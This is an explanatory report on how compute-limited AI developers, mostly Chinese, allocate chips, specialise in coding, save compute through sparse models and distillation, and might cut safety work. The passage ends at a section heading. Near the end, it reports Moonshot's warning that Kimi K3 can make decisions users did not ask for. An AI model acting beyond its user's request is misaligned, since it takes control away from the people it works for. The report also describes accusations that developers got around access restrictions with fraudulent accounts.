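# What compute-constrained AI developers specialize in, and what happens to their safety work

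## How large the compute gap is and what developers spend compute on

A compute-constrained AI developer is a company that builds AI models with several times less computing power, or compute, than its leading competitors. Compute here means specialized chips and the hours they run. Most of the well-documented cases are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax. US chip export limits, which began in October 2022, restrict all four. Mistral in France is another case, and xAI and Anthropic have each at times had less compute than OpenAI and Google.

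A compute-constrained AI developer has to divide limited chip time among training larger models, running experiments that show which training methods work, serving paying customers, and doing safety work, such as testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Whether safety work continues depends partly on how scarce chip time is and what the developer already uses it for.

### What the chips do

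A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the developer adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant or a coding agent, and developers also use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. It often involves reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces the successful attempts. Inference means running the finished model for users. Each answer costs very little, but the total cost grows with the number of customers.

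Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify, so much of their inference runs on other people's chips. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower gain some of a leader's abilities without spending as much as the leader did.

A simple rule gives the approximate size of a training run, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

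training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate text to learn from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress,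 gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. It gives a speculative figure ten times as high for OpenAI's o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match with R1.

The cost of a training run can be estimated from its FLOP, the speed of the chips and their rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips in a main training run achieve 15 to 35% of their peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% and $2, near the middle of those ranges, V3's run would take about 2.4 million chip-hours and cost a little under $5 million, assuming the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used. A thousand chips could finish it in about a hundred days.

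### Where the money goes

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on compute. Denain and Wu estimate that they took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12% of $216 million for Z.ai and 23% of $141 million for MiniMax, in twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The rest goes to work such as running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released.

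One would expect followers to put a larger share of their compute into final runs, because the leaders have already shown what works and followers need fewer experiments. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't. Without its Hailuo video models, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%, though this figure is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Three companies are too few to show whether followers generally do this. Still, most of a constrained developer's research compute seems to go to exploration, and safety tests have to compete with those experiments for chips.

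Both Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. Epoch AI set them beside press reports of Anthropic's finances:

| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (Jan–Sep 2025) | Z.ai (Jan–Jun 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
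| Other | not separate | 27% | 15% |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

Compute accounts for more than half of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The biggest difference is in inference, because Anthropic serves many paying users and Z.ai had very few in early 2025. Annualized, total compute spending was about $240 million at MiniMax and $385 million at Z.ai. Anthropic's was $6.8 billion, roughly 28 times MiniMax's and 18 times Z.ai's. The percentages in the Anthropic column are less precise than the others because they rely on projections from December 2025 and second-hand reporting.

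None of these accounts lists safety as a separate item. Tests of dangerous capabilities would fall under R&D compute, filters on live traffic under inference, and the people who design both under staff. An outsider therefore can't tell from the accounts what share goes to safety work at Anthropic or any other developer in the table.

### Counting chips

Dollars are an awkward measure of compute because prices differ and some chips are not sold to everyone. The usual alternative is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip based on its rated peak speed. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about 1 million, and xAI (now part of SpaceX) 615,000.

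The estimates have wide margins of error. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Anthropic's relies on a leaked memo in which OpenAI assessed Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, so Anthropic may have been further behind for much of that year than the December chip count suggests. Anthropic has since grown very fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

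These figures cover the chips developers use, whether or not they own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of theirs and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Chinese developers' use is hard to measure because Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only US developers so far. Any estimate for China therefore has to start from national totals, which come in three parts.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is a little over a million of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. The count excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling the authorities and journalists have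 caught.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was legal in most cases until November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports, for example, that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute that was commercially available to rent, and King thinks the true total is probably near the lower figure.

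The central figures add up to about 2.4 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million, based on what Chinese companies seem to need. That is close to a colleague's count of supply, though the author acknowledges that they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out. If either number is roughly right, China's entire AI industry, including its shopping recommendations and video feeds, had only about one and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone was using.

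Chinese chipmakers will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the upper end of the uncertainty range, the share is still only 6%. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, because US controls restrict the supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4% for 2026, using assumptions it describes as very generous to Huawei, and expects 2% in 2027.

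### Short of chips, or short of something else

The gap in investment is slightly smaller than the gap in chips. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for US data centers. Rhodium attributes this roughly sixfold gap to shortages of both chips and finance.

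A shortage of chips and a shortage of money are different problems. Tencent's investment fell gradually in 2025 because it had trouble obtaining AI chips, which a larger budget would not have fixed. MiniMax and Z.ai were short of revenue as well as chips. In the periods in the table, MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai almost twelve times. (Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* gives a ratio of two to three for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but its data support that only for Anthropic.) xAI has had more chips than it needed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it agreed in 2026 to rent out an entire data center, Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The tenant was Anthropic, which had more demand than its own chips could meet.

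Developers can also be short of staff. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, which makes it harder for DeepSeek to keep people the American companies want. A company with plenty of chips, money and people may still be short of time if a rival is about to release a model.

Safety work uses all of these, in different proportions. Filtering every answer takes inference chips continuously. Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, takes mostly people. Holding back a finished model for another month of tests takes time and costs sales. So a developer that is badly short of chips can still pay for some kinds of safety work, and its lack of compute justifies some omissions better than others.

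### The November 2026 rule

Renting compute abroad became much harder on November 19, 2026, when a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,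 Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers.

The threshold is low. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article on a German news site, equates it to about 750 H100 or 330 B200 chips. Under the assumptions above, 750 chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in four and a half months, but would have no capacity left for the experiments that make up most of the work.

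The same article relays what insiders told Reuters and The Information about release delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and now aims for the end of the year, but the new restrictions may delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also reports that Moonshot, which relied heavily on Nvidia chips abroad to develop Kimi K3, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. These forecasts come from anonymous sources at companies with an interest in how the rule is applied, and the sources spoke when the rule was a week old.

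### How far behind the models are

Constrained developers' models trail by surprisingly little given the size of the compute gap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the best open-weight models, many of them from constrained Chinese developers, had been about four months behind the best closed models since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025. An October estimate that Epoch AI lists put the lag in cyberattack and defense skills at six to seven months.

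OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 20 months earlier. If capability depended on compute alone, the company's models would lag by roughly 20 months rather than four. Some of the difference may not be real, since developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks. The rest must come from ideas that spread, more efficient methods and distillation. Epoch AI doubts that these can fully make up for a tenfold compute gap across all capabilities, but finds that distillation saves much more compute for a developer that only wants a narrow set of skills.

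## Which capabilities constrained developers choose

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all train large language models, and by 2026 all four were working on coding and agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The four developers differ more in what they left out or put off. For example, DeepSeek's main models could not read images until September 2026. MiniMax earned most of its money from video and companion apps before it turned to office work.

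### What each developer built

DeepSeek has kept the narrowest range of the four. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put research ahead of products, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* recounts that he chose not to turn the company's sudden fame in early 2025 into a large consumer business. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 as a text-only model for reasoning, coding and long context (inputs of up to a million tokens, or several long novels). The Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which ChinaTalk translates, attributed the decision to put off multimodal training (training on images, sound or video as well as text) mainly to shortages of computing power and cash. According to KrASIA, which publishes 36Kr's reporting in English, Liang has said that training AI well doesn't require images, but that developers will have to add them eventually. Five months after V4, DeepSeek added them in V4.1-Flash, which it trained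 on text and images together from the start (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026).

Moonshot started with agents. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter text model that Moonshot trained on a large collection of synthetic tool-use tasks. With K2.5 it began training on text and images together, and in July 2026 it released K3, which takes text, images and video as input. Programmers are important customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding start-up, used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and that DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work.

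Z.ai also puts coding first, but it sells mainly to organizations. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure, and that its job advertisements name government institutions and state-owned energy and finance companies as target clients. Its flagship GLM models were still mainly text-based in summer 2026. When its chief scientist, Jie Tang, asked users that June what the next model should include, vision was a frequent answer.

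About 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from consumer products such as the AI companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo. It earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. Its newer language models are for coding agents and office work.

Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger companies with other businesses to pay for AI, and they pursue many kinds of AI work at once. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max combines coding, vision and office work in one model with 2.4 trillion parameters. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1 also processes images. Both companies are hiring for robotics and wearable devices.

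### What the job postings show

Wu and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI, tried to infer strategy from hiring. They collected 1,604 postings from the careers sites of six Chinese companies, as the sites stood in June 2026, and read the job descriptions for signs of what each company was building. Their appendix lists eight areas and links to one or two postings wherever they found any:

| Area | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax | Z.ai | ByteDance (Seed) | Alibaba (Qwen) |
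|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and coding agents | yes | yes | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Role-play and companions | yes | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Image and video generation | none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Voice | none | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AI for science | none | none | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robotics | none | none | none | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware and wearables | none | none | none | none | yes | yes |
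| Cars | none | none | none | none | none | yes |
| Areas out of eight | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that start-ups focus narrowly on language models while the big platform companies work across more areas. This describes DeepSeek and Moonshot well but Z.ai less well, since Z.ai was hiring in six of the eight areas, only one fewer than ByteDance. Two of Z.ai's postings were for robotics, in a new unit for exploratory research.

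A "yes" can rest on a single posting, so the table doesn't show how much money or compute goes to an area. A "none" is even weaker evidence, because a company may have all the staff it needs in an area and not be hiring. DeepSeek also had only 47 postings, which left fewer chances for a side project to appear. The blank for coding at MiniMax is almost certainly misleading, because MiniMax builds coding models. Safety isn't one of the eight areas, so the table can't show whether anyone was recruiting for it.

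The comparison also doesn't isolate compute, because Alibaba and ByteDance have more money and customers than the start-ups, as well as more chips. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the big companies' hardware supply chains and their freedom to make large research bets. The start-ups' narrow focus could come from being small and young as much as from being short of chips.

Side projects don't always compete with flagship models for the best chips. Z.ai trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. The model has 16 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues estimate is 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest models. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. If so, training a small image model takes up little of Z.ai's scarcest resource, the chips it can use to pre-train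 large models.

### Efficiency as a specialty

The constrained developers have also specialized in getting more out of each chip. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst interviewed in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), argues that a shortage of compute pushed Chinese developers to find methods that need less of it, while American developers could use more chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their designs, so outsiders can see how they save compute.

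#### Sparse models

In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router picks a few blocks of parameters, the experts, for each token and skips the rest. V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, or 3%. DeepSeek's earlier V3 used 5.5%. The router in Moonshot's K3 picks 16 of 896 experts. Using fewer parameters per token saves arithmetic but not memory, because all the parameters have to be loaded in case the router picks them. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 chips.

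DeepSeek also made a smaller version, V4-Flash, and comparing the two shows which abilities need a large model. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with both models at their highest reasoning effort, and the compute figures from the rule 6 × active parameters × tokens:

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active and total parameters | 13 billion of 284 billion | 49 billion of 1.6 trillion |
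| Main training run | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Competition programming (LiveCodeBench) | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Harder mathematics (Apex) | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 56.9% | 67.9% |
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA-Verified) | 34.1% | 57.9% |

With four times the training compute, a model scored 2 points higher in competition programming and 24 points higher in recall of facts. Some of the gaps are small because both models score near the maximum, but the gap is also modest on Apex, where both score well below it. A small model can work through a problem at length, but it can't recall a fact it never stored. So a developer short of training compute gives up less by concentrating on mathematics and programming than by trying to build a model with broad factual knowledge. However, long reasoning uses more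 compute for each answer, which offsets part of the saving.

#### Compressed and sparse attention

Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, it compares each new token with every earlier one, so the millionth token takes about a thousand times as many comparisons as the thousandth. The model must also keep a record of every earlier token in fast memory. This record, called the KV cache, limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

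V4 shortens the record in two ways, in alternating layers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains both in its guide *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In one kind of layer, the model merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, and a fast, rough search picks the entries most relevant to the current token. A million tokens become 250,000 entries, most of which the model doesn't use for that token. In the other kind, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800, few enough for the model to compare the current token with all of them. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because the details of nearby words often matter.

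When processing a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much cache memory. V4-Flash uses 10% as many operations and 7% as much memory. DeepSeek's figures give low-precision operations less weight than high-precision ones. The savings apply to very long inputs, and on a short question V4-Pro probably uses more operations than V3.2, because it activates 49 billion parameters instead of 37 billion. V4-Pro is also less accurate at full length, scoring 0.59 on a test of finding specific items in a million-token text, compared with above 0.82 for texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

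Reducing the compute needed for long context matters most for agents. Every file an agent opens and every error message it gets stays in its context, so a coding agent can easily accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task. DeepSeek had a pressing reason to reduce this compute. It said in a footnote to its V4 announcement that it could serve only a limited number of V4-Pro requests because it lacked high-end chips, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's new systems shipped in volume.

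V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token in its main cache, so a million tokens take less than a gigabyte, a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. It also activates only 8 billion parameters while reading and 16 billion while writing, which suits agents because they read much more than they write.

#### Specialists merged into one model

For V4, DeepSeek also changed how it does post-training. It first trained separate copies of the base model on different kinds of work, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each copy learned from good examples and then from reinforcement learning in its own field. DeepSeek then trained a single model, the student, to imitate more than ten of these specialists at once. The student writes its own answers, and the training software compares its probabilities for each next token with those of the specialists:

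loss = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The weight wᵢ is the importance DeepSeek assigns to specialist i. Training lowers the total loss, so the student learns to write code like the coding specialist and proofs like the mathematics specialist.

DeepSeek uses this method because training every skill in one mixed run, or averaging the specialists' parameters, often makes some skills worse. The method probably also saves compute, because a specialist's probabilities give the student something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning may give only a single pass or fail for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

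#### How much efficiency is worth

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch announcement, puts K3's "overall scaling efficiency" at about 2.5 times that of K2, meaning that the same amount of training compute goes about 2.5 times as far. It credits a sparser model, better data and two design changes, which *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains. With the first change, three of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size summary and update it as the model reads, so the compute per token in those layers doesn't grow with the length of the text. The second lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. In an earlier Moonshot experiment, a model with the second change matched a standard model with 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain. Most of the 2.5-fold gain must therefore come from the other changes, but the announcement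 doesn't break it down.

K3 came a year after K2. OpenAI's compute grew more than 2.5-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, so that gain alone would not have kept Moonshot level with OpenAI even if OpenAI's own methods had not improved, and they surely did. Leading American developers rarely publish their designs, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese developers are more efficient or just more open about their methods. DeepSeek and Moonshot do publish their designs, so any rival can copy them.

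### Distillation

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training their own model to predict a stronger model's worked solutions. For example, a developer might want its model to fix bugs in large programs. With reinforcement learning alone, the model has to attempt each bug many times, and it learns little from most early attempts because they fail. With distillation, it learns from solutions produced by a model whose developer has already run the compute-intensive trial and error.

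A strong model can help in other ways too. It can write practice tasks, and it can grade answers that no automatic test can check, which otherwise takes many paid human judges. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models for all of this, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

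| | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, use of tools |

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, and in DeepSeek's case traced them to individual researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

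These numbers are small next to a main training run. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would total 65 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Distillation on this scale can't replace the main run, but it can replace much of the compute-intensive search in post-training, where developers teach skills like coding. This is also why it saves the most compute for a developer that wants only a few skills.

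Other accusations were similar. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions in order to collect its models' outputs. In April the White House warned of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). After K3 came out in July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). In September three US security agencies named six companies, which ExecutiveGov lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

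In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation about K3 and added that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry has a point about distillation, since Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model. However, K2.5's weights are public, so nobody needed false accounts to use it. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers outside the dispute saw no evidence for the claim about K3, and that some pointed instead to the model's technical innovations.

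Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls. Still, Anthropic's account is specific enough that some distillation by all three developers seems likely. It is much less clear how much distillation explains. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are few for a company that size, and Claude's answers could hardly have supplied V4's attention design. The agencies also claim that distillation let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost, which DeepSeek gave as $5.6 million. That figure is close to what V3's size implies for the final run alone, so if it is misleading, the reason is that it excludes the cost of everything before that run.

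### Whether DeepSeek V4 is good at everything

If DeepSeek concentrated on some abilities at the expense of others, its scores should be uneven. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas:

| Area and benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
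| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software: PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science: GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

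V4-Pro's scores are uneven. It came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests and within 6 on both science tests, but it trailed by 39 points in cyber and 33 in abstract reasoning. In coding, supposedly a specialty, it was 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public set of bug fixes, but 34 behind on PortBench, which requires rewriting a program in another language. CAISI built PortBench and has never published the tasks, so no developer could have trained on them.

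GPT-5.4 mini's scores weaken the case that V4-Pro reflects deliberate specialization. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper model from a company with plenty of compute, but its scores follow almost the same pattern across the tests as V4-Pro's. V4-Pro was clearly ahead only in mathematics, by 3 to 7 points. Its uneven scores therefore look less like the result of specialization and more like what any model somewhat below the frontier would show, because the easier tests no longer separate good models from very good ones.

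CAISI combined the results into a single scale and put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own estimate is three to six months, and on the benchmarks it chose, V4-Pro looks about as good as models that were then two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which counts in its favor, but it capped the number of tokens each model could use on the agent tasks and estimated V4-Pro's cyber score from only part of the test. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI compared, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

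That result was soon out of date. According to KrASIA, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash a few weeks after K3 came out. The model was the same size as before, but it beat the preview of V4-Pro on DeepSeek's coding and agent tests through better post-training alone. V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent benchmarks, according to DeepSeek, but trails them in vision and on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. One would expect a model that small to lack some of that knowledge.

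### Kimi K3 as a counterexample

Moonshot's compute is constrained, but its K3 model is large and broadly capable. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, and activates about 104 billion for each token, over three times as many as K2. On MMMU-Pro, which includes questions about charts and diagrams, it scored 81.6% against 81.2% for Claude Fable 5. On Terminal Bench 2.1, it came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's comparison, K3 trailed Fable 5 most on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, scoring 43.5% to Fable 5's 53.3%.

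Adding vision to a language model is expensive because one model has to be trained on both images and text. The vision encoder, which turns an image into something the language model can use, is a small part of the model, with only about 400 million parameters in K3. KrASIA quotes a researcher who says a combined model costs more than "one plus one", because images compete with text and code for the same parameters. In experiments for K2.5, Moonshot found that adding images late in training temporarily made the model worse at text, and that including a small share of images from early on worked better.

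Moonshot seems to have given K3 vision mainly for coding. A model with vision can write a web page, look at a screenshot of it and fix what looks wrong. In one test, the browser company Puter planted five visual errors in a page, and K3 found all five with no false alarms. K3 also debuted at the top of a leaderboard where people compare websites built by models. It reads images and video but writes only text. Its vision therefore extends its coding specialty, which makes K3 a weaker counterexample on breadth than on size.

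Moonshot could evidently afford the final training run for a model this large. It hasn't revealed how many tokens it used, but if it used as many as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times K2's. At the cost per operation of V3's run, which DeepSeek says cost $5.6 million in total, that would be roughly $35 million, a small amount compared with the $2 billion Moonshot raised in May 2026. The experiments before the final run must have cost several times more.

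Chips may also have been less scarce than they look, since Moonshot could use Nvidia chips abroad. A White House official claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagrees (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Without a count of Moonshot's chips, we cannot tell whether K3 shows what a constrained developer can do or whether Moonshot was less constrained than DeepSeek.

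The price reflects the model's size. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, while Z.ai charges $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek charges $0.87 for V4. Fable costs $50. Moonshot's head of enterprise business still said in July that the number of parameters would keep rising (Zhang, 2026, *China’s Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk’s Grok 4.5 Claim*).

Moonshot warns that K3 can be too proactive, a side effect of the emphasis on long tasks. When a request is ambiguous or something small goes wrong, K3 may make decisions the user didn't ask for, so Moonshot advises customers to write explicit limits into their instructions.

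### Why so many chose coding

One possible reason constrained developers choose coding is that computers can check code. A developer can run a program against a set of tests and reward the model if it passes, without a human judge. Mathematics problems with known answers work the same way, and DeepSeek likewise distinguishes tasks that simple rules can check from tasks that traditionally need a lot of human labeling. But automatic checking saves people's time more than it saves compute. To train V4 as an agent, for example, DeepSeek built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated test computers at once. Automatic checking also helps OpenAI as much as Moonshot, so it explains why developers in general work on coding, but not why constrained developers in particular would.

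Customer demand is a second reason to specialize in coding. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by the time it released K3. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do a reasonably good job on about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. A company behind the leaders can sell a lot of good-enough code at that price. People in the industry told KrASIA that coding is now a basic requirement, and that a company outside the top tier may not get to compete in the next stage.

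Imitation probably played a part. Anthropic had prioritized coding early, and ChinaTalk suggests that the success of Claude Code helped shift DeepSeek's focus towards coding agents. If Anthropic's accusations are right, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also targeted the abilities Claude was best known for. Imitation is hard to separate from revenue as a motive, because they would have been copying a product that sold.

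A shortage of compute explains the choice of coding least well. Alibaba and ByteDance have more chips and chose coding too, while MiniMax was short of chips and still built a video generator, which does not save compute. Scarcity better explains what developers leave out. DeepSeek put off images mainly because it lacked compute and cash, according to 36Kr, while Alibaba did not have to choose. Even there, personal judgment matters. One industry source told KrASIA that a few people, "or simply the boss", may decide a model's size and selling points.

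### Developers that stopped training general models

Some developers have stopped building their own general models. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, stopped training very large models in early 2025. Part of its training team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and the company turned to selling business software that runs on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Baichuan, another Beijing start-up, narrowed its work to medicine, also in 2025, and built its medical model Baichuan-M2 on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The German company Aleph Alpha gave up competing on general models in 2024 and concentrated on software that helps companies and governments use AI.

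These companies no longer need chips for a huge training run, so they can use the chips they have for a particular group of customers. They also start from another developer's model and inherit its safety training, good or bad.

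## The case that scarcity crowds out safety work

If a developer puts off image training to save chips, one might expect it to put off safety testing too. The argument has four steps:

1. Safety work uses compute and staff that could make the model more capable.
2. A developer that is behind loses more from each unit it diverts, because it has fewer of them.
3. Customers and investors pay for capability they can see, and they rarely see safety work.
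4. So when a constrained developer has to leave something out, it leaves out safety work first.

The argument is strongest for safety work that costs the same regardless of a company's size and that customers never notice, and much weaker for other safety work.

### What safety work displaces

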